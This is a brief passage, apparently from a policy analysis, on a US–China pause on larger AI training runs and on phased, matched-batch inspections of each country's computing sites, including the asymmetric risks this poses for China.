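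The standstill on larger training runs would reduce the danger because it applies from the first day, although inspectors could not fully check it yet. The two countries could also open their sites in matched batches, with each batch covering the same share of its country's computing power, so that neither learned much more than it revealed. Satellites can already spot many of the largest data centres, so the count would mainly expose smaller and secret ones.

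The objection is still stronger for China than for the United States. If each country revealed a tenth of its computing power, China might expose only a few sites, but it would have more trouble replacing them if they were lost. The United States could compensate by opening its first batch before China does. It would give up little by doing so if it began with large commercial sites whose locations are already public.
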